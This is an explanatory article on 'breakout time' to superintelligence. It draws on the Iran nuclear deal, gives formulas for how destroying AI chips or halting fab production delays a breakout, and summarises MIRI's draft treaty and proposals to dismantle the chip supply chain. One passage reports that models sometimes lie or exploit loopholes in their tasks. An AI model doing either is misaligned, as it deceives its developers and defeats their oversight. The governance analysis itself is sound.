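# Breakout time to superintelligence, and how destroying AI chips or halting their production would lengthen it

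## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a company, country, alliance or secret project would need to reach superintelligence from the chips, models and methods it has today, if it went as fast as it could. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it meant the time a country would need to make the material for a bomb. People who work on international limits on AI borrowed it because there too, if one party to an agreement cheats, the others need enough time to notice and act.

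Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define the term more loosely, as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. One scenario they examine is a standoff in which the great powers restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. They think the standoff can last only if each country can detect and respond to a dangerous project within the breakout time. They add that countries could make this easier by monitoring each other more closely or by lengthening the breakout time, for instance by dismantling data centres and chip factories.

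### The Iran nuclear deal

A uranium bomb needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors also use enriched uranium, though usually below 5%, so a country can own thousands of centrifuges for a civilian purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the time such a country would need to make material for a weapon depends on its enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment of the uranium it feeds into its centrifuges.

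The negotiators of the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), worked on both. The White House's summary of the framework for the deal, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, breakout time was the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kilograms enriched above 90%.

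| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | at least 1 year |

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, with its stock held at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed about 65,000 centrifuges, 13 times as many, to break out in four weeks instead of a year. Breakout time in this calculation is inversely proportional to the number of centrifuges. By the same proportion, the deal's cuts in centrifuge numbers explain only part of the increase in breakout time from two to three months to a year. The number enriching uranium fell by about half, which would have lengthened breakout time to four to six months. Counting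 from all 19,000 installed machines, the number fell by a factor of just under four, which gives about seven and a half to eleven months. The rest of the increase presumably came from the smaller stock, which set Iran's starting point further back, and from the removal of 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. In March 2022 a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said it was "probably less than one week". The Congressional Research Service reports that a return to the old limits would no longer have restored the full year. Iran could have put the better centrifuges back into storage, but its engineers would still have known how to run them.

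Even at its most precise, the estimate covered only the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb. As the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains, Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into a metal core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. A country would also be unlikely to rely on a single untested bomb, and producing material for several would take longer. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but US intelligence thought it more likely to use secret ones, a route that arms controllers sometimes call "sneak-out".

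US officials knew this. One told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was a useful way to quantify what the negotiators wanted and that it helped sell the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response. The target was based on how long governments take to act, and the negotiators then looked for limits on equipment that would achieve it.

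### Chips, models and methods

Today's AI models are programs built around a very large set of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer combines it with the weights, step by step. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model. They run it on enormous amounts of text or on practice tasks, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly so that it does better. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without training it again.

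Training and inference both consist of huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations, which AI developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). AI chips do many of these operations at once, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" means both the chips and the work they do. Chip factories are called fabs. Governments that want to limit compute can act on the chip stock, meaning all existing AI chips that work, or on the fabs that add to it.

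In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes how a lab divides its chips among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The same chips can do all three, so an inspector can't tell what the chips in a building are for just by counting them. Similarly, a centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can go on to make weapons material.

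AI improves through algorithmic progress as well as through more chips. Algorithmic progress means better methods, including new model designs, training recipes and data, that let the same compute produce more capable AI. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, existing chips can do twice as much towards that result. Researchers account for both chips and algorithms with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

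AI models can do part of this research. If they come to do most of it, better models would find better methods faster, which would produce still better models. This might lead to a rapid acceleration known as an intelligence explosion, and its speed is one of the main uncertainties in any estimate of breakout time.

### What must be settled before there is a number

An estimate of breakout time has to specify the group, what it starts with, how hard it tries, and what counts as the finish, because there is no single breakout time for "the world" or for "AI".

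Breakout time can range from months to more than a decade, depending on which group is measured. Gan models a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The country needs 12 months to catch up, but would need only 4.4 with as much compute as the leader. These figures measure the time to reach the leader's frozen level, not superintelligence, and Gan offers them as an illustration, not as estimates for any real country. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which one side hides 1.5% of its compute from inspectors for a secret project. Alexander reports a calculation that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

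The starting point consists of the group's chips, the weights it holds and the methods it knows, all of which can change while an agreement is in force. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI, but the chip stock keeps doubling every six months. If the follower starts to cheat at the beginning of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, although the gap is the same. The JCPOA had a similar weakness. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that the growth in centrifuges Iran had planned for the later years of the deal would reduce breakout time to four months by year 13.

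Iran also shows how much breakout time depends on the endpoint chosen. In May 2025, the country could have made enough material for one bomb in less than a week. But US intelligence agencies thought it would need three to six months to make the material and build the bomb, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

For AI, the possible endpoints are further apart and harder to recognise. Breakout time could be measured to AI that can automate AI research, to AI that could help someone build a biological weapon, or to superintelligence, which itself has more than one definition. Barnett and Scher use the word only for AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, which is a higher bar than outperforming the best individual experts. A higher bar means a longer breakout time, so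 two people who disagree only about the endpoint can give different figures.

Breakout time also depends on how much effort "as fast as it could" implies. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed still puts only half its compute into making models more capable, with 5% for safety and the rest for customers. A government in a crisis might cut off the customers and go faster. A group that has to stay hidden would go slower, since it can't use the data centres that inspectors watch. The same country therefore has at least two breakout times, one for an open dash with everything it owns and one for a covert project. The official one-year figure for Iran was for an open dash, while US intelligence worried more about a covert project.

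### Forecasts and takeoff

Breakout time is how long the group would take to reach superintelligence if it tried as hard as it could. It is easy to confuse with a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but a forecaster also has to guess what people will choose to do, such as how much companies will spend, whether governments will step in, and whether a war will interrupt the supply of chips.

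Breakout time can be very different from the time until superintelligence actually arrives. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive. Under Plan A, the deal between the United States and China that the group recommends, it arrives in 2040. The two countries stop making their models more capable in 2035, when the models are about as good as the top human experts. They start again in 2040 and reach superintelligence that year. Their breakout time late in the pause is therefore probably a year or less, and it would be about as short if they intended to wait until 2100. A small country with few chips, by contrast, could have a breakout time of decades even when a foreign company is about to build superintelligence.

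Breakout time differs from "takeoff", the period between AI at roughly human level and superintelligence. Takeoff is measured from a capability milestone, while breakout time is measured from today, whatever the group's current capability. In Gan's model, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and it lasts 18 months at full speed. A lab one year short of the first milestone therefore has a breakout time of about two and a half years. A lab 15 months past it has three months left, even though it is only halfway by Gan's measure of capability.

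### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with uranium depends on frontier AI also needing a scarce physical input that inspectors can trace. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few fabs can make them. Alexander points out that all of these companies and fabs are in the United States, in China or in places that depend heavily on one of the two, and that most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the data centres' demand for electricity makes them detectable. Even if a state put a data centre inside a mountain, the power lines would still run above ground, or burying them would leave visible traces. The page says detection looks feasible so long as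 training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

Tracing uranium or chips also depends on inspectors' access to sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and as of November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors back into them, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors could not confirm where about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% had gone.

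In a breakout calculation, AI chips are closer to centrifuges than to enriched uranium, the usual comparison, because they do the work and their number sets the pace. The best model a group already has is more like its stock of enriched uranium, because it determines how much work remains. The main difference is that a better model also speeds up the remaining work, while starting with 60% enriched uranium instead of natural uranium leaves much less to do but doesn't make the centrifuges faster. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Nobody has measured that factor, but if it is roughly right, limits on chips alone would delay a group less if it already had very capable models. Barnett and Scher likewise conclude that once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute,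 and that countries might have to delete their strongest models. They also say that verifying such deletions looks difficult.

AI chips also already belong to many companies in many countries, so an agreement would have to begin by finding them through power use and sales records. The JCPOA, by contrast, bound one country that had never built a bomb and whose declared centrifuges were under inspection. Barnett and Scher warn that the existing stock of chips may already be enough for some of the activities that worry them. If so, halting new production would come too late to prevent those activities.

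Knowledge also spreads more easily in AI. A country can lose practical know-how even though bombs cannot destroy knowledge, as David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, remarked in the Miami Herald about Israel's killing of Iranian scientists. This is partly true of AI, since some of the skill needed to train large models is held by teams and not written in papers. But a lab that learns a better training method can often use it on the chips it has, while a country that learns a better centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuges. Model weights are even easier to pass on, because a copy works as well as the original. In Gan's calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from what it picks up from the leader. That share follows from the model's assumptions and is not taken from data.

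Finally, physics fixes roughly how much uranium any country needs for a bomb. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, and algorithmic progress lowers the amount. Alexander expects that AI which takes a city-sized data centre to train today may one day take only the hardware of a university laboratory. Because the requirement is unknown and falling, it is harder to set a minimum AI breakout time by treaty, as some people propose. Iran's breakout time fell when it installed centrifuges or built up its stock of enriched uranium, and inspectors with access could count both. But a group's AI breakout time can fall when a researcher elsewhere publishes a better training method, even if nothing an inspector could count has changed.

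## How chips and algorithms set the breakout time

A simple formula shows how far a cut in chips lengthens the breakout time. Let E be the effective compute a group still needs to reach superintelligence, and let R be the effective compute it can spend on that goal each year. As long as its chips and algorithms stay the same, its breakout time in years is

T = E/R

If someone destroys 90% of the group's chips, R falls to a tenth and T becomes ten times as long, so a one-year wait becomes ten years. If only 1% of the chips survive, the wait becomes a hundred years. Nobody knows E, so these figures illustrate how the quantities interact and are not estimates for any real country or company.

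E depends on the models a group already has. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips, which might have about the same breakout time as one that permits 2N chips but no model stronger than Anthropic's Fable 5.0. In this example, a group that starts from Fable 5.0 has about twice as much work left.

R is larger than the amount of compute a lab uses for research today. If the lab in Gan's model cut off its customers, it would have nearly twice as much compute for research. It could therefore lose almost half its chips and still do as much research as before.

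### Destroying chips or halting production

Destroying chips lowers R at once, while halting production stops R from growing. Suppose a task would take ten years with today's chips, but the chip stock doubles every year. In the first year, the growing stock does as much work as today's chips would do in 1.4 years. It does 2.9 years' worth in the second year and 5.8 in the third. That adds up to just over ten, so the group finishes in about three years. If every fab stopped today, it would need the full ten years.

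Some forecasters expect faster growth. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year from March 2025 to December 2027. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. The ten-year task would take 2.7 years at the first rate and 1.9 years at the second, so halting production would gain slightly more time.

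Destroying chips without halting production causes only a short delay in this example. If the stock doubles in a year, the fabs make as many chips in that year as exist today. A group that lost 90% of its chips but kept receiving new ones on schedule would have its original number again after 11 months. It would finish the ten-year task in 3.3 years instead of 3. If the fabs also stopped, the task would take 100 years.

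If a group is close to its goal, destroying chips delays it more than halting production does. A task that needs one year with today's chips would take nine months if the stock doubled yearly. Halting production would add only three months, because chips that already exist would do most of the computing. Destroying 90% of the stock while the fabs keep running would add seven months. With both, the task would take ten years.

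Growth in the chip stock also weakens any rule about how labs may use their chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that holds back for a year while its compute quadruples. The lab can then follow the same research path as one that started at full speed with half its compute, but using only an eighth of its own. A rule that capped research at an eighth of a lab's chips would slow the lab at first, but after a year it would allow as much research as the lab did before the rule.

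### What better algorithms take back

Suppose now that production has stopped but algorithms keep improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a chip does three times as much effective work after one year as it does today, and nine times as much after two. If g is the continuous rate of improvement, the group's yearly output after t years is R multiplied by e^(gt). Adding up the output until it reaches E gives

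T = ln(1 + gE/R)/g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For yearly tripling, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. Waits that would have been 1, 10 and 100 years with fixed algorithms shrink to about 0.7, 2.3 and 4.3 years.

Destroying 90% of the chips still makes E/R ten times as large, but it no longer makes the wait ten times as long. A group with a tenth of its chips can do as much work per year as before once its algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year. The group is then where it would have been today with all its chips, plus whatever work it has done in the meantime, so the loss delays it by at most 2.1 years, however long the original wait. Destroying 99% of the chips doubles the maximum delay to about 4.2 years. The delay is shorter for a group close to the goal, because the work it does in the meantime is a larger part of what remains, which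 is why going from a one-year to a ten-year task adds only 1.6 years.

The same formula describes a growing chip stock, with the stock's growth rate in place of g. When chips and algorithms both improve, the two rates add up. Davidson (2023) also adds growth rates in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which calculates the length of a takeoff as a distance in effective compute divided by the speed at which developers cross it. That speed is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. A production halt would remove most of the growth in the last two, though a developer could still move more of the existing chips into one run.

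For a task that needs ten years with today's chips and algorithms, the formulas give these breakout times:

| | Algorithms stand still | Efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, stock doubles yearly | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% of chips destroyed, fabs keep running | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Production halted, no chips destroyed | 10 years | 2.3 years |
| Production halted and 90% of chips destroyed | 100 years | 4.3 years |

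The strictest policy adds 97 years to the breakout time if algorithms stay fixed, and about two years and eight months if they triple in efficiency each year. Halting chip production alone adds seven years in the first case and about seven months in the second.

These gains depend heavily on g. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Destroying 90% of the chips would delay a distant group by one year if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and by 3.3 years if it only doubled each year.

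In the formula, the group also applies each new method at once, even in the middle of a training run. In practice a run mostly keeps the recipe it started with, so a group with few chips may finish sooner by waiting for a better recipe than by starting a run that will take years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, waiting is faster whenever the run would take more than about 11 months. If all of E had to go into a single run, the ten-year task would take 3.1 years instead of 2.3. Destroying 90% of the chips would still add 2.1 years.

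According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), multiplying chips by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, and researchers lack the measurements at several scales needed to test this. If some methods work well only on very large numbers of chips, a group with few chips gains less from them. Destroying chips would then lengthen the breakout time more than the formula suggests.

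### When chips set the speed of research

The formula treats g as independent of chips. This suits a small covert project that can read research published elsewhere, but not a world in which everyone loses their chips. Labs find better algorithms by using chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run the AI models that do the research.

Holding g constant also leaves out the possibility that research speeds up as AI does more of it. Davidson simulated the period from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. With best-guess settings, this period lasted about 12 years if only people did the research and about five years if AI helped.

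In the main model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), the only input to algorithmic research is the compute that labs spend on experiments. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of that compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does efficiency. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. The model assumes that more or better researchers, human or AI, would not speed up progress, which rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone.

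The AI Futures Project does allow for an explosion of that kind. It estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought uses the estimate to calculate speed-ups of 25 and about 600 times as compute grows under Plan A.

If the estimate also holds for cuts in compute, an explosion would take five times as long for a group that lost 90% of its chips and 25 times as long for one that lost 99%. This is an extrapolation from an estimate of the effect of adding compute, and the relationship may not hold for a group with hardly any chips left.

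In the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), cutting chips by some factor again lengthens the breakout time, but by a smaller factor. The speed of research depends on the amount of research labour and on the compute for experiments, and each has diminishing returns. Researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. With median settings, 30 times as many AI researchers speed up progress only 2.8 times, while making each of them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times. A group that loses chips loses copies of its AI researchers, but the remaining copies can still think as fast as before.

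Davidson and Houlden's median settings also allow a rough check on the factor of five. If the number of AI researchers and the compute for experiments both fall to a tenth, research slows by a factor of about four to six, depending on whether the penalty for working in parallel applies to all research effort or only to labour. Davidson and Houlden use both versions. In their simulations, halving the initial speed doubles the length of the whole explosion, so this slowdown would make the explosion take about four to six times as long.

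Gan and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assume a weaker effect. In both, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 guessed at an even weaker effect. These researchers expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

| How many times as long research takes | With 90% fewer chips | With 99% fewer chips |
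|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's estimate, run backwards | 5 | 25 |
| Davidson and Houlden's median settings | 4–6 | 16–40 |
| Gan's square-root rule | 3.2 | 10 |
| Interviewed researchers, same rule applied twice for 99% | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The interviewed researchers were thinking of their own work, in which a cut in compute leaves the number of researchers unchanged. But when AI does the research, a cut in compute also reduces the number of researchers. Their answer is therefore probably too low for an intelligence explosion, but it may be roughly right while people still do most of the research.

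Halting chip production would also lengthen the takeoff in this kind of model. Gan's 18-month takeoff depends on compute that keeps growing. If production stopped at the start and the lab kept all its chips, the same equations would give about 32 months. If the lab also lost 90% of its chips, the equations would give about 100 months.

The two ways of modelling algorithms give very different results for large cuts in chips. If better methods come from outside the group, destroying 99% of its chips adds about four years at most. If the group has to develop those methods using its own chips, the same cut can lengthen a one-year breakout time to 25 years. Destroying one country's chips while others keep publishing research would therefore delay breakout much less than destroying the same share everywhere. A real group would fall between the two cases, since even a covert project with good access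 to published research has to run some of its own experiments.

### What both models leave out

A training run may need a minimum number of chips, below which it would take too long to be worth starting. Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments also use about as much compute as training a leading model. A group that fell below the minimum might have to stop until algorithms improved. Both models use a group's total number of chips, regardless of how many can work together, so in them the group would only slow down.

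The minimum also affects whether a group can cheat unnoticed. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarises a 2026 paper on verifying AI treaties, estimates that inspectors could miss up to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents even if the owners did not actively conceal them. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. A pause therefore looks enforceable as long as the largest necessary computation takes more chips than that, though owners who tried to conceal their chips might be able to hide more.

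A government could also shorten its breakout time by pooling chips that many companies own. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a US project that combines private compute and spends a share of national income similar to the Manhattan Project's or the Apollo programme's. It estimates that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest at the time of writing. Part of the increase would come from buying more chips, but if a country's chips belong to rival companies, a single national project may still have a much shorter breakout time than the largest lab alone.

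Having a hundred times as many chips would not make a group's breakout a hundred times faster, because some steps take time however many chips it has. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Producing a stock of newly designed chips takes many months, and building new fabs takes years.

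Fixed steps also limit how much destroying chips lengthens the breakout time. Suppose a group has a breakout time of one year and spends three months of it on steps that don't depend on chips. If losing 90% of its chips makes the other nine months of work take five times as long, its breakout time becomes four years, rather than the five it would be if every step slowed that much.

E is even harder to estimate. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI able to do 20% of them, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. That range is for a single training run of human-level AI, whereas E is for superintelligence and includes experiments. If E were equally uncertain and algorithms stayed fixed, the high estimate of T would be ten million times the low one. With algorithmic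 efficiency tripling each year, the two estimates would differ by at most about 15 years. Algorithmic progress therefore makes breakout time less sensitive to errors in E, for the same reason that it makes breakout time less sensitive to the number of chips.

A discovery could also lower E suddenly, whereas both models assume smooth progress. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks that radically better designs that work with far less than frontier compute are rare. But an agreement that lasted decades would give researchers a long time to find one.

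The existing chips may also not be enough to reach superintelligence at all. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project simulates what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. In some runs, superintelligence follows within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and developers need more compute to reach superintelligence. In those runs, a production halt could delay superintelligence for as long as the halt lasted, even if nobody destroyed any chips.

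## The case for destroying chips and ending their production

Supporters of a full halt to frontier AI development argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that a single failure could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case in the most detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI published it in November 2025 with the full text of a draft agreement.

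Scher and colleagues start from the premise that developers don't write an AI model's goals by hand. Training shapes its behaviour, and nobody can yet inspect the weights and say with confidence how the model will act in a new situation. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers their developers tried to block, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of these problems in more capable AI, when people may be unable to recover from a mistake. They believe the result would be human extinction, but their argument would hold even if the chance were only 10%. Governments already impose strict safety rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

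A government that plans to stop AI development just before a model acquires a dangerous ability could act too late, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Waiting also makes stopping harder, because once a model exists that can automate AI research, inspectors have to police the use of every copy of it as well as the training of new models.

A halt would also have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach today's frontier, and it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

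Some supporters of a halt also favour targeting chips because they expect dangerous AI to become cheaper to build, which would force governments to choose between letting terrorists build it and spying on everyone to prevent that. They argue that removing the chips and fabs early would avoid this choice, because the authorities would then need to watch only one small, highly specialised industry. The argument weakens with time, since each year adds more chips to find and stronger models that anyone can download.

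### The MIRI draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. Its members would limit the number of operations a training run can use instead of limiting the trained model's capabilities, because nobody can predict those capabilities well enough.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | up to a week |
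| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods | a week to two years |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | over two years |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training for an existing model | Banned | over ten weeks |

The ban would begin a little below the compute used to train strong models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so the limits would have little effect unless inspectors knew what large data centres were doing.

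For that reason, every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site within 120 days. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The deadline looks optimistic, because in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, so whether hidden chips would defeat a halt depends on what a covert project could do with the other 1.5%.

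Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and would rerun some of the declared work to check the operators' declarations. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Operators could therefore link their chips with slow cables, which would let them run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

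Fabs could keep making AI chips, with inspectors tracking each chip from the factory to a declared site. Any fab that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop. The coalition's executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow countries to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build up enough capacity to break out quickly after leaving the agreement.

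A weakness of the MIRI draft is that its council must approve each inspection of a suspected secret site by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits on training but lets a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections. That removes the veto, but the two countries would have to accept that smaller ones could outvote them. Under the MIRI draft, each would rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

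The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to be ready for one that lasts decades. One possible condition they list for ending the pause is a years-long record of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They also suggest that governments may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions.

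A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then pursued superintelligence, the other members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort air strikes on its data centres. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and Scher and colleagues concede that penalties may not stop a determined state. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

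### The chips that would keep running

The MIRI draft would therefore leave almost all AI chips intact. People could keep using the versions of ChatGPT and similar services that existed when the agreement began. Companies could train small models, and the coalition could exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside the declared sites.

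Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided against it. They agree that destruction would lengthen the breakout time if algorithms didn't improve, because a country that wanted to cheat would first have to learn to make chips, which is slow and hard to hide. They suggest that building the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more if the existing chips and the supply chain were gone. But they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so the longer breakout time doesn't clearly justify shutting off all AI chips.

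The draft still relies on the ability to destroy chips quickly. It gathers them into known sites partly so that other countries can disable them if a member starts a dash for superintelligence. Unlike destroying chips in advance, this keeps them usable as long as everyone complies. But other countries would have to notice the dash and act within a short breakout time. They might also have to attack the data centres of a nuclear power, since the United States and China have the most AI chips.

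The decision to keep the chips also depended on how capable AI models were at the time. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could focus on training and worry less about what existing models were doing. They warned that checking inference would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models kept improving before an agreement took effect. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement signed now would have to check inference more strictly than the draft describes, ban the strongest existing models, or turn off more chips.

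### Dismantling the supply chain

Other supporters of a halt want governments to get rid of the chips and the means of making them. They would start with the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three of its plants support the processes that most of these processors use. These plants all depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

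Under one version of the plan, governments would buy out the affected companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed over an unrecorded chip. They would then keep track of people who had worked in the industry, so that nobody could restart it in secret. The plan's supporters say this would require nothing close to mass surveillance.

A participant in the online discussion of Plan A suggested going further by having China and the allies of the United States destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the fabs, the EUV machines, and the equipment needed to build EUV machines. They would also break up the teams at the companies involved, so that skills spread across many employees would be lost. Governments could then watch for new fabs, which the participant thought would be much easier than enforcing Plan A's restrictions on algorithms.

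Another participant would end production of new lithography machines, including an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, and shut down the existing ones. Nobody would need to destroy existing chips, because the stock would shrink as they wore out. Scher and colleagues put the usual working life of an AI chip at a few years. It is that short partly because owners replace working chips with better ones, so many chips would probably last longer after a production ban.

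Demolishing fabs to stop AI chip production would also stop some smartphone chip production, because fabs use some of the same processes for both. The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem. If governments leave a fab standing, they can stop it making AI chips while it continues to make phone chips. Inspectors can tell the finished products apart because AI chips have far more fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Supporters of demolition reply that phones and laptops have improved little in recent years, and that consumers would lose little except AI if AI hardware went back about a decade. That may be true of the quality of new devices, but people would still need replacements, which the remaining older fabs would have to make.

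### Why fewer chips would not be enough

Most people who want a halt also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would offset the time gained by removing chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the ten-year task from the previous section would take just over six years, even with 99% of the world's chips gone and no new ones made.

Scher and colleagues point out that, at the same rate of improvement, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. The limits on training runs would also have to fall. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 after about four years, and anyone could then train it on 16 chips in a week without approval. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.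 Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

A sudden advance might come without the warning that steady improvement would give. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' normal progress in one step. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning, the current approach to AI, that needs far less compute, and an agreement based on counting chips would then fail.

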